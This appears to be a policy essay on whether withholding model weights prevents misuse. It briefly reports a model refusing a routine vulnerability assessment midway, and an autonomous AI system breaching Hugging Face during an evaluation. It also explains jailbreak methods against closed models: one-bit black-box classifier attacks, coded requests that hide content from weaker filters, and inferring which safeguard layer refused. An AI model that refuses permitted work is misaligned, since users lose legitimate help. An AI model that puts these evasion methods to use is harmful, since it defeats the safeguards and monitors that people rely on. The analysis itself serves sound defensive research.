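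| | Disclosure helps attackers little | Disclosure helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Disclosure helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military |

The letter's signatories place open weights in the open-source case. This is plausible for a model that could do little harm without safeguards. A model that could significantly help weapon makers belongs in the right-hand column, because releasing it would give attackers that ability as well as information about the model's flaws. If defenders would also gain a lot, it is an information-sharing case, where much depends on who gets access.

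Swire also distinguishes secrets by how often attackers can test them. A hidden trap may work well the first time an enemy attacks a military base, but it works much less well if attackers can easily try many times and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. Attackers can also test a chatbot repeatedly, although account bans make this harder. A developer should therefore expect attackers to learn roughly what its classifiers block. They will not get the weights by asking repeated questions, so Swire's argument against obscurity applies more strongly to hidden safeguards than to hidden weights.

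Disclosure matters more to defence when a system has many independent users and no central authority can make them all install a fix. An open-weight model is in this position after release, because legitimate users need to hear about its flaws and the developer has no private way to reach them all. On a hosted service, a private report may get a flaw fixed for everyone. Swire's model of disclosure therefore gives a good reason to publish flaws in AI models that are already open, but not in itself a reason to release the weights of a closed one.

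### When safeguards blocked the defenders

A recent incident illustrates the letter's claim that defenders need capable models of their own. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models from commercial providers. They had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that blocked them.

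Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on its own computers. The model helped staff work through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline and identify which credentials the attacker had touched. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data and stolen credentials within Hugging Face's systems.

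In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) presented the incident as American safeguards getting in the way of a defence. Hugging Face did not know at first which model had powered the attack, but on 21 July OpenAI linked the incident to one of its own model evaluations. The education company DeepLearning.AI wrote in a commentary, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, that a closed model had caused the attack and other closed models had failed to help, while an open one had assisted the defence.

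The incident is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders. Provos reports a smaller example, in which a model refused to continue a routine vulnerability assessment after two of its seven steps. The incident also shows that a model can do serious damage while its weights stay private. But it is poor evidence about whether closed weights keep outsiders from misusing a model, because the attack came from the developer's own testing, not from a customer who had bypassed the safeguards.

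Hugging Face, which has a business interest in open models, advised defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves, but said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed developers could meet some of this need by approving trusted security teams in advance, as some already do for certain customers. Those teams would still have to send their attack logs, which may contain working credentials, to another company during an emergency.

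## Whether attackers break closed models without the weights

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading AI models since November 2023. It found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it attacked, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. These systems included closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so withholding the weights has not stopped expert attackers from bypassing safeguards. But some models took far more work to break than others, and in some tests the attackers had help that an ordinary customer would not get.

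### How long expert attackers need

The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for help making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but after thousands of automated questions it listed the materials and equipment and gave step-by-step instructions. The institute reports such findings to the developer, which then tries to fix the problem.

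Some models have become much harder to break. The institute compared two that were released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025, and found that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort in the later one. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that over six months the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, which is still only about one working day. This is probably the same result.

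The improvement is also uneven. Davies reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. He attributes the improvement to developers' engineering work, because more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

More recently, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to help with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

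The institute also broke the next model, GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, though they had inside information that real attackers wouldn't have. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the testers reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

These times come from specialists, so most attackers would presumably need longer. The institute also warns that its comparison of the two models measures only whether a model complies, not whether its answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

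### An automated attack that saw only "blocked" or "not blocked"

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had one of the best records of any safeguard. People had spent more than 3,700 hours red-teaming them and found only one fully successful attack. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* presented an automated attack that beat them.

The attack used only black-box access. For each request, the institute saw only whether the classifier had flagged the text, which *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the paper on the method, describes as a single bit of information. Earlier automated attacks needed more, such as the classifier's confidence scores or a library of existing jailbreaks. The institute found a way to measure its progress from yes-or-no answers alone, by sending a very large number of requests. Hiding a classifier's scores therefore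 slows an attack but does not rule it out.

The institute tried the attack on Anthropic's system and on the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. It then asked harmful biology questions it had not used to develop the attack, and scored each answer by checking for specific technical details.

| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | About 660,000 | About 800,000 |
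| Cost | About $330 | About $210 |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% (0% without it) | 75.6% |
| Average of the best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with the attack and added prompting | 68% | Not reported |
| Best-of-50 score with added prompting | 80.4% | Not reported |

The added prompting used basic strategies for getting fuller answers from the model, so 68% is probably closer than 25.5% to what a competent attacker would get. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. The OpenAI result is narrower because an input classifier is only one layer of a service's safeguards.

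The low dollar figures exclude most of the work. The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute has kept the code and some details private to make copying harder. It also used accounts exempt from bans, while an ordinary customer would probably have been banned after repeated flags.

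These conditions matter because, as the institute acknowledges, Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers, who would have less time and send fewer requests. The institute's result shows that a well-resourced team can beat the classifiers, but an amateur could not have done the same for $330.

The cost is also hard to compare with the 3,700 hours of human red-teaming, since months of expert research add up to many hundreds of hours. More importantly, a developer can patch the one jailbreak a person finds, but the institute can then use its general method to search for another for a few hundred dollars.

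Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed countermeasures against this attack. The institute doubts that better classifiers would be enough, because the method can learn from any classifier that judges one exchange at a time. The institute recommends traffic-level monitoring, since the attack triggers many flags during its search.

### Large differences between closed models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested what a much less skilled attacker could do. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks carried out in July 2026 on four closed models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

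The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online communities. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The harmful requests used for testing covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, the researchers first tried every attack on a few requests in each field and dropped the attacks that failed on more than half. Attacks that passed a second, larger screening were then tested on 72 requests per field. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field.

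| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, puts the cost of finding one at random in cybersecurity alone at about $24. FAR.AI cautions that its cost figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with its own tools and are not market prices.

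The two figures of more than $14,000 are statistical estimates. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The researchers calculated the minimum an attacker would probably have to spend if a universal jailbreak existed but was that rare.

The counts for the weaker models may be too low. On 600 examples that people had labelled, the automated grading missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. But the grading did not check whether the dangerous information was correct. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because some jailbreaks are more severe than others.

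The zeros for Claude and GPT are also weaker evidence than they look, because Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, which do not change in response to what the model does. They deliberately left out adaptive methods, including the British institute's automated attack. They also found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, which the institute broke in six hours. OpenAI had updated its safeguards after the institute's attack, so the two teams may not have tested the same system. Still, skilled people who can learn from each failure will probably find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks misses.

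All four developers withhold their weights, yet the estimated cost of a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between them. The difference must come from each developer's safeguards. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of checks on requests, answers, the model's reasoning and its internal activations. They say that methods other developers already use would have prevented the failures they found.

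A newer model doesn't necessarily have better safeguards, either. The red-teamer's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four fields, the number for Grok 4.5 was about the same or higher.

FAR.AI worries that someone refused by one service can move to another. This limits what a careful developer can achieve alone, at least for tasks that a less protected model can also do. If only the better-protected model can do the task, the attacker still has to break that model's safeguards.

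### How useful a jailbroken model is

A jailbreak helps an attacker less if it makes the model's answers worse. Researchers call this drop in quality the "jailbreak tax", and earlier studies found that complicated jailbreaks could cause a large one. A large drop would leave anyone who got past a developer's safeguards with a much less capable model.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Most came from people who had attacked real safeguards, including bug-bounty participants and government red-teamers. The researchers used five sets of multiple-choice science questions as a proxy for harmful biological ability. They tried ten ways of asking with each jailbreak and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

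When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% (7.1 points) when set to think for as long as possible. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Much of the difference comes from the 19 of the 28 jailbreaks that put the request and answer into a code. Stronger models can decode the question and then answer it, but weaker models often can't decode it, so they have little chance of answering.

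The averages include many jailbreaks that Anthropic's classifiers would stop. Zhu and colleagues tried each jailbreak with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models that the classifiers protect. Most jailbreaks almost never got through. Some complicated codes got past the classifier 52% to 92% of the time, but reduced the model's ability by about a third. The British institute's automated attack got through 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%.

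Zhu and colleagues used Anthropic's latest classifier for that test, so the result supports the institute's doubt that a better classifier alone would stop the attack. But Anthropic's own staff ran the attack, so the study does not show whether an outsider could have sent enough requests to develop it without losing their account.

Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on harder tasks. The average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that relied mainly on recall. In a preliminary test on a task where the model had to act on its own, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. Multiple-choice questions may therefore underestimate the loss on the long projects that worry developers most.

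However, an attacker will use the best jailbreak available, not an average one. OpenAI used an automated search to find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of actions. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers of frontier models should not count on jailbreaks to meaningfully reduce a model's ability when they argue that it is safe.

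### A theoretical limit on filtering

Even good classifiers miss some harmful material. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult cases, its monitoring for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. More training might improve these rates, but there is a mathematical reason to think some filters can never catch everything.

Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. Developers have a strong incentive to use such filters, because running a second model as large as the first on every request would be expensive. In outline, the argument for input filters is:

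1. The filter can spend only a limited amount of computation on each request, and the model can spend more.
2. There are puzzles that are quick to create but that nobody can solve without a certain amount of computation, even with many computers working at once.
3. An attacker can hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that is too hard for the filter but not for the model.
4. The filter cannot tell this request from a harmless one, so it must either let both through or block both. If it lets them through, the model solves the puzzle and reads the harmful request.

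The second step, that such puzzles exist, is an assumption. Cryptographers have not proved it, though many find it plausible, and much of modern encryption rests on similar unproved assumptions. The argument also needs a model that can solve the puzzle and will follow what it finds inside. Ball and colleagues prove that there can be models for which no input filter that uses little compute is effective, but not that any particular commercial model is one of them. They reach a similar conclusion for output filters in some circumstances.

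If the assumptions hold, keeping the filter's design secret does not help. The argument applies to every filter below the computing limit, so the attacker does not need to know which one the developer uses.

The coded jailbreaks in Anthropic's study look like a rough practical version of the same problem. Opus 4.5 could decode messages that Haiku 4.5 could not, so a filter with only Haiku's abilities might miss a request that Opus can decode. This gap may grow if a developer improves its models but leaves its filters unchanged.

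A developer can avoid the theoretical limit by giving the filter as much computing power as the model, if it is willing to pay for it. It can also monitor the model's activations. Once the model has worked out what a request means, its internal calculations may reveal something not visible in the text. Such a monitor can still make mistakes, but it does not have to solve the puzzle separately. The proof also does not directly apply to measures outside the filter, such as closing an account after suspicious behaviour.

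### What attackers pay when they lack the weights

The British institute's testers needed one jailbreak for the model's own refusals and another for the classifier. For the first, they used a basic jailbreak that a person had found, and they say these are much easier to develop than attacks on classifiers. Most of the work, including the hundreds of thousands of requests, went into beating the classifier. Someone with a copy of the weights could have run the model without the classifier and avoided that work.

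Withholding the weights therefore makes attackers get past the classifiers, but how difficult that is depends on how good the classifiers are. FAR.AI needed about $58 and mostly public techniques to attack Grok 4.5, while the institute needed months of research before it could run an attack on Anthropic's classifiers for $330.

OpenAI accepts that any model will probably have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. Its automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 hours of computing on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100. Few attackers could afford a search of that size. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks using the best jailbreak, and none after OpenAI made further changes. But that last result covers only a jailbreak that OpenAI had already found and fixed, and the British testers, helped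 by inside information, found others within hours.

Attackers can also keep trying, so even a high refusal rate may not protect a model for long. Astra has a 91.5% refusal rate on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. If every attempt were independent, it would have a 41% chance of refusing ten in a row (0.915¹⁰) and about a 1% chance of refusing fifty. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 59%, would have a 0.5% chance of refusing ten. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. Some approaches always fail, and attackers learn from their mistakes.

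OpenAI uses a similar idea in one of its tests of Astra's refusal training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automated attackers adjust their approach over a conversation, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test and on a fixed set of jailbreaks, but OpenAI had expected the second result because it had generated those jailbreaks by attacking its older models. Neither test includes the classifiers that protect the public service.

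How much a jailbreak matters also depends on what the attacker could get elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has proposed a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale gives scores from zero to three for how much ability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak scores zero for added ability if existing tools can do the same thing. The scale is still a draft, and the forum advises against relying on it yet.

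On this view, a $58 jailbreak may matter little if an open-weight model offers the same help, while one that took months to develop could be very serious if it unlocks something no other model can do.

Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. FAR.AI found a much larger difference among closed models alone, though the two comparisons use different measures and so are not exactly comparable. Even so, for someone trying to jailbreak a model, the quality of a closed developer's safeguards may matter more than whether the weights are private.

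Breaking a closed model also becomes easier if attackers share what they find. The first person may need months of work or a lot of computing power, but others can reuse a published jailbreak with little effort until the developer blocks it. So far, most of the people known to have put in the large effort needed to break Anthropic's classifiers have been testers who reported the results to the company.

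## How much a secret safeguard design adds

When the British institute broke GPT-5.6, its testers knew things about the safeguards that ordinary customers do not. A developer that withholds its weights usually also keeps some of this information private, which may include its classifiers' scores, the rules for what they block, which layer blocked a request, and the system prompt. An attacker could learn all of this without obtaining the weights. Most of the evidence on how much this secrecy slows attackers comes from testers who were given some of the information by developers.

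### What testers did with inside information

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described letting government experts examine their safeguards. The experts came from the British institute and from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both teams versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. Anthropic also gave them prototypes of unreleased safeguards, documents on the safeguards' architecture and known weaknesses, its detailed content policy, and direct access to the classifiers' scores.

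The testers found several kinds of flaw in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, some before release and some after. Certain false statements in a request could get it past the classifiers entirely, and Anthropic patched that flaw. The testers also got harmful requests through in coded form, and Anthropic improved its detection in response. They found a universal jailbreak that Anthropic could have patched individually, but Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness. The testers also tailored universal jailbreaks to Anthropic's defences, which led Anthropic to change its filters. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

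OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement. From May 2025 the British institute looked for universal jailbreaks in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI gave the testers models with certain guardrails removed, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans. In response to more than a dozen detailed reports from the institute, OpenAI retrained parts of its classifiers, changed how it enforced its policies, and fixed settings that had let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

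Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI understand how the system was built. CAISI later attacked the released product and found two security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The team then found a way to combine them with an attack on the AI itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. These flaws endangered the product's users and did not help anyone misuse the model. But they suggest that attackers need more than knowledge of a design, since skilled testers who had studied this one still underestimated its flaws at first.

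Everyone involved says the inside information helped. Anthropic says the scores sped up the discovery of flaws and the documents let testers concentrate on promising areas. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits non-public tools and details of the safeguards. But none of the three accounts describes a second team attacking the same systems without the information, so we can't tell from them how much time it saved.

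The companies also provided several kinds of help at once, and only some of it was design secrets. A model without guardrails and an account that is safe from bans are exemptions from the developer's controls, and an attacker could not get either by reading a leaked document.

### Slower attackers and unfound flaws

OpenAI concludes that real attackers, who lack the institute's access, would have found some of these failures much harder to discover, which suggests that secrecy had been protecting the service.

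The same results also suggest that secrecy can leave flaws unfixed. The testers found some of the flaws because the companies had shared their secrets. Outside researchers without that access might have missed those flaws, so the companies would not have known to fix them, and a patient attacker could have found one later and told nobody.

Hiding a safeguard's design makes its flaws harder to find for both attackers and outside defenders, as Ross Anderson argued about software. Secrecy delays attackers, and the delay is most useful if someone with full information uses it to look for flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI shared design details with only a few trusted testers, which helped defenders more than it helped attackers.

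OpenAI seems to have used the time well, since it reports that the institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger over the collaboration. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account. That protection comes from monitoring and would remain if the design became public. The improvements were not a permanent solution, though, since the institute later broke the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 within hours.

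### Hiding which layer refused

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how much protection a single secret adds. The researchers, from FAR.AI and the British institute, built layered safeguards around an open-weight model, with one classifier checking requests and another checking answers. They then tested the system with unambiguously harmful requests.

Existing attacks never succeeded against the best version of the layered safeguards. A new attack designed for such safeguards succeeded on 71% of requests when the attacker could tell which layer had blocked each attempt, and on 33% when the attacker could not tell and prepared the attack on a different set of safeguards.

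The drop from 71% to 33% doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the layer, because the second attacker also had to prepare without using the target system. To save time, the researchers chose the best versions of the second attack by testing them on individual layers, which a real attacker could not do. The second attack took only 15 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 507 for the first. It also sent the target far fewer requests, so monitoring would be less likely to catch it. Hiding the layer may therefore make attacks less reliable without making them require much computing.

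The percentages come from a fairly small model, so they don't show how a commercial service would perform. The researchers expect the second attack to fail against a service that checks an answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does. But they also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking the layers separately. Anthropic's programming interface showed which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could infer this for GPT-5 from indirect signs.

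McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make all refusals look similar, for instance by having the main model write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision. They also recommend sending each request through every layer, even after one has blocked it, so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer did so. This would presumably require some extra computing. Finally, they advise against exposing classifiers, or close relatives of them, through open-weight releases or moderation services that outsiders can query. A classifier is also harder to attack remotely if the developer trains it on private data or builds it from a private model.

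There is separate evidence that keeping a model's origin secret can be useful. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, found that jailbreaks prepared on a public model work best on models fine-tuned from it. An attacker can prepare these jailbreaks without access to the fine-tuned model. A company that builds a closed product on an open-weight model therefore helps attackers if it names that model.

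For Fable 5, Anthropic has not followed the advice about similar refusals. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, explains that when a classifier blocks a request, the response usually names one of four policy areas: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The label helps honest customers, because harmless work can also trigger the classifiers. A programmer who sees that a security tool has triggered the cyber classifier can send the request to another Claude model.

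The label gives attackers some information too, but Anthropic still hides the classifier's score. Hiding the label as well would probably not stop the most capable attackers, since the institute's automated attack required only information about whether a classifier had flagged a request.

### What refusals and replies give away

Some design secrets lose value as people use the service, as Swire's argument about repeated attacks implies. With each refusal or answer, an attacker can at best halve the remaining possibilities for what a classifier blocks, so ten results could narrow 1,024 possibilities to one. Real attackers are less efficient, but they can send far more than ten requests.

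A developer can recover some secrecy by retraining a classifier, since what attackers learned about the old one may no longer be true. Design documents do not leak through ordinary use, but if someone publishes them, the developer can make them obsolete only by changing the design.

Weights are much harder to learn through a service, partly because they contain far more information. The institute's attack got past Anthropic's classifiers with about 660,000 requests, each of which revealed one bit of information. LLaMA 65B, an early open-weight model from Meta, has 65 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about a trillion bits, more than a million times as much as the attack obtained.

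Ordinary replies contain more than one bit each, but their words reveal little about individual weights. An interface can reveal more if it also returns numbers from inside the model. In early 2024, OpenAI and Google let programmers see and adjust how likely their models were to choose certain next tokens (words or parts of words). Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used these features to recover the final layer of some OpenAI models with only the access a customer has.

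The final layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token it could produce next:

scores = W · g(p)

Here p is the text so far, g(p) is the internal state (a list of h numbers), and W is the table of weights that makes up the layer. There are many more possible tokens than numbers in the internal state. In LLaMA 65B, there are 32,000 tokens and h is 8,192, so the scores can vary in only 8,192 independent ways. This pattern reveals h and, with enough scores, also reveals W, up to a mathematical transformation.

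For two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, the researchers recovered the layer for under $20. For versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo they recovered only the hidden dimension, h, which OpenAI asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering the full layer would cost about $2,000 or $8,000, depending on the version.

The recovered layer is a small part of any model. In LLaMA 65B, it would contain about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below it and no immediate practical use for the layer itself. But they did uncover the hidden dimension, h, which OpenAI had kept private and which gives a clue to a model's overall size.

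After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. The researchers suggested, as one defence, that customers shouldn't be able to see and adjust the odds in the same request, because doing both made the attack ten times cheaper. Restrictions like this also affect honest programmers, who adjust the odds to control what the model writes. Another team discovered the same weakness at about the same time, and Carlini and colleagues think malicious attackers would probably have found it even if nobody had published it.

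### Publishing what the classifiers block

In July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed list of the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not supposed to block. Many of these requests are "dual use", meaning the same skill can help both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
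| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks on a company's systems; finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing patches; responding to security incidents | Allow it, apart from false alarms |

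Anthropic also monitors use offline, so a request that gets past the classifiers may still attract attention later.

Attackers can learn from the list which requests they would have to disguise, but they could have learned much of this by testing requests. The list doesn't show how the classifiers detect a dangerous request or the exact score at which they block one. Anthropic treats its system prompts as even less sensitive. It publishes them and doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal them.

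Public rules also make it easier to judge whether a safeguard has failed. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work that the company's classifiers block only as a precaution, and that weaker models found the same flaws. Outsiders can assess an argument like this more easily if they know where the developer meant to draw the line.

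Anthropic originally hid Fable 5's safeguard against helping rival AI developers. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's reason: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time, and Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could target requests more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

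This is a clear case of using secrecy in place of a stronger design, which Kerckhoffs's principle warns against. The secrecy had some value, because an attacker who gets a poor answer cannot be sure that a safeguard caused it. But it left honest customers equally unsure. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting these requests.

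### Inside access without publication

Developers can let outsiders check their safeguards without making the designs public by giving a lot of information to a few vetted people, as the arrangements with CAISI and the British institute do. In June 2026 Anthropic promised US government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the partners can test both before a broad release. It will also share any new safeguards it builds in response to a significant jailbreak for independent testing.

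CAISI has tested Fable 5's classifiers from before and after the Amazon report. Anthropic says the agency's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also says the newer version blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

Bug bounties involve many more people but usually give them less information. Anthropic accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws. Anthropic has found that public bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtler problems that require deep technical knowledge.

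Reporting programmes depend on a different kind of secrecy, because the person who finds a jailbreak has to keep it quiet until the developer fixes it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives a jailbreak the full score for discoverability if the technique is already public, and zero if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. On a hosted service this secrecy only has to last until the fix, whereas a developer that relies on a secret design has to protect it for as long as it uses the design.

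In an audit, outsiders might review a company's testing without attacking the system themselves. OpenAI has had external assessors review its methods and evidence, and says it addressed the gaps they pointed out. It hopes to do this more widely where outsiders can't practically run a test. An assessor who reviews a test can notice that it was badly designed, but is less likely to find a flaw that the company's own testers missed.

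All these arrangements leave developers a lot of control over what outsiders can examine. Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models because those were the only commercial models they had permission to attack. The collaborations with CAISI and the British institute were voluntary, and much of what the public knows about the results comes from the companies whose safeguards were tested.

Sharing inside information with testers also risks leaks, more so for some kinds of information than others. A developer can provide classifier scores and unprotected models through its own servers and end that access at any time. But it can't take back what testers learn from architecture documents, and anyone who copies the documents could pass them on.

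## What the operator controls when the model runs on its own servers

A leaked design document may help an attacker prepare, but the attacker still has to reach the model through the developer's servers. Two events in 2026 tested how much control that gives the developer. In June the US government ordered restrictions that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release, and in September Anthropic described how people had misused its other models.

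### Monitoring across many accounts

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, includes a biology case that shows what monitoring can add to a classifier. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work altering the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

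The classifier had blocked every message about the application, but Anthropic's staff were worried enough to investigate. They traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with military connections, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time could not have detected this network.

Monitoring also helps when no single exchange looks harmful. A China-based company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product. The scale of the deception was visible only across many conversations.

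Monitoring depends on records. The chikungunya platform sent its requests through a service with "zero data retention", which does not keep the content of messages. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any later model that is at least as capable. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic will not use the data for training.

An account's history can also be misleading because several people may use the same account. Anthropic found a reseller's account that carried messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. In another case, an attacker targeting European political parties and media spent a month using only stolen access keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use the service. The attacker's requests blended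 in with the rightful owners' requests.

Even with good records, staff have to judge what people intend. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Bans and identity checks

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The company does not explain the increase there, which could reflect better detection, more fake accounts or more users. The totals cover every kind of violation.

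Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, so about one appeal in ten succeeded. This doesn't give the error rate for all bans, because someone with thousands of fake accounts is unlikely to appeal, and some honest users won't bother.

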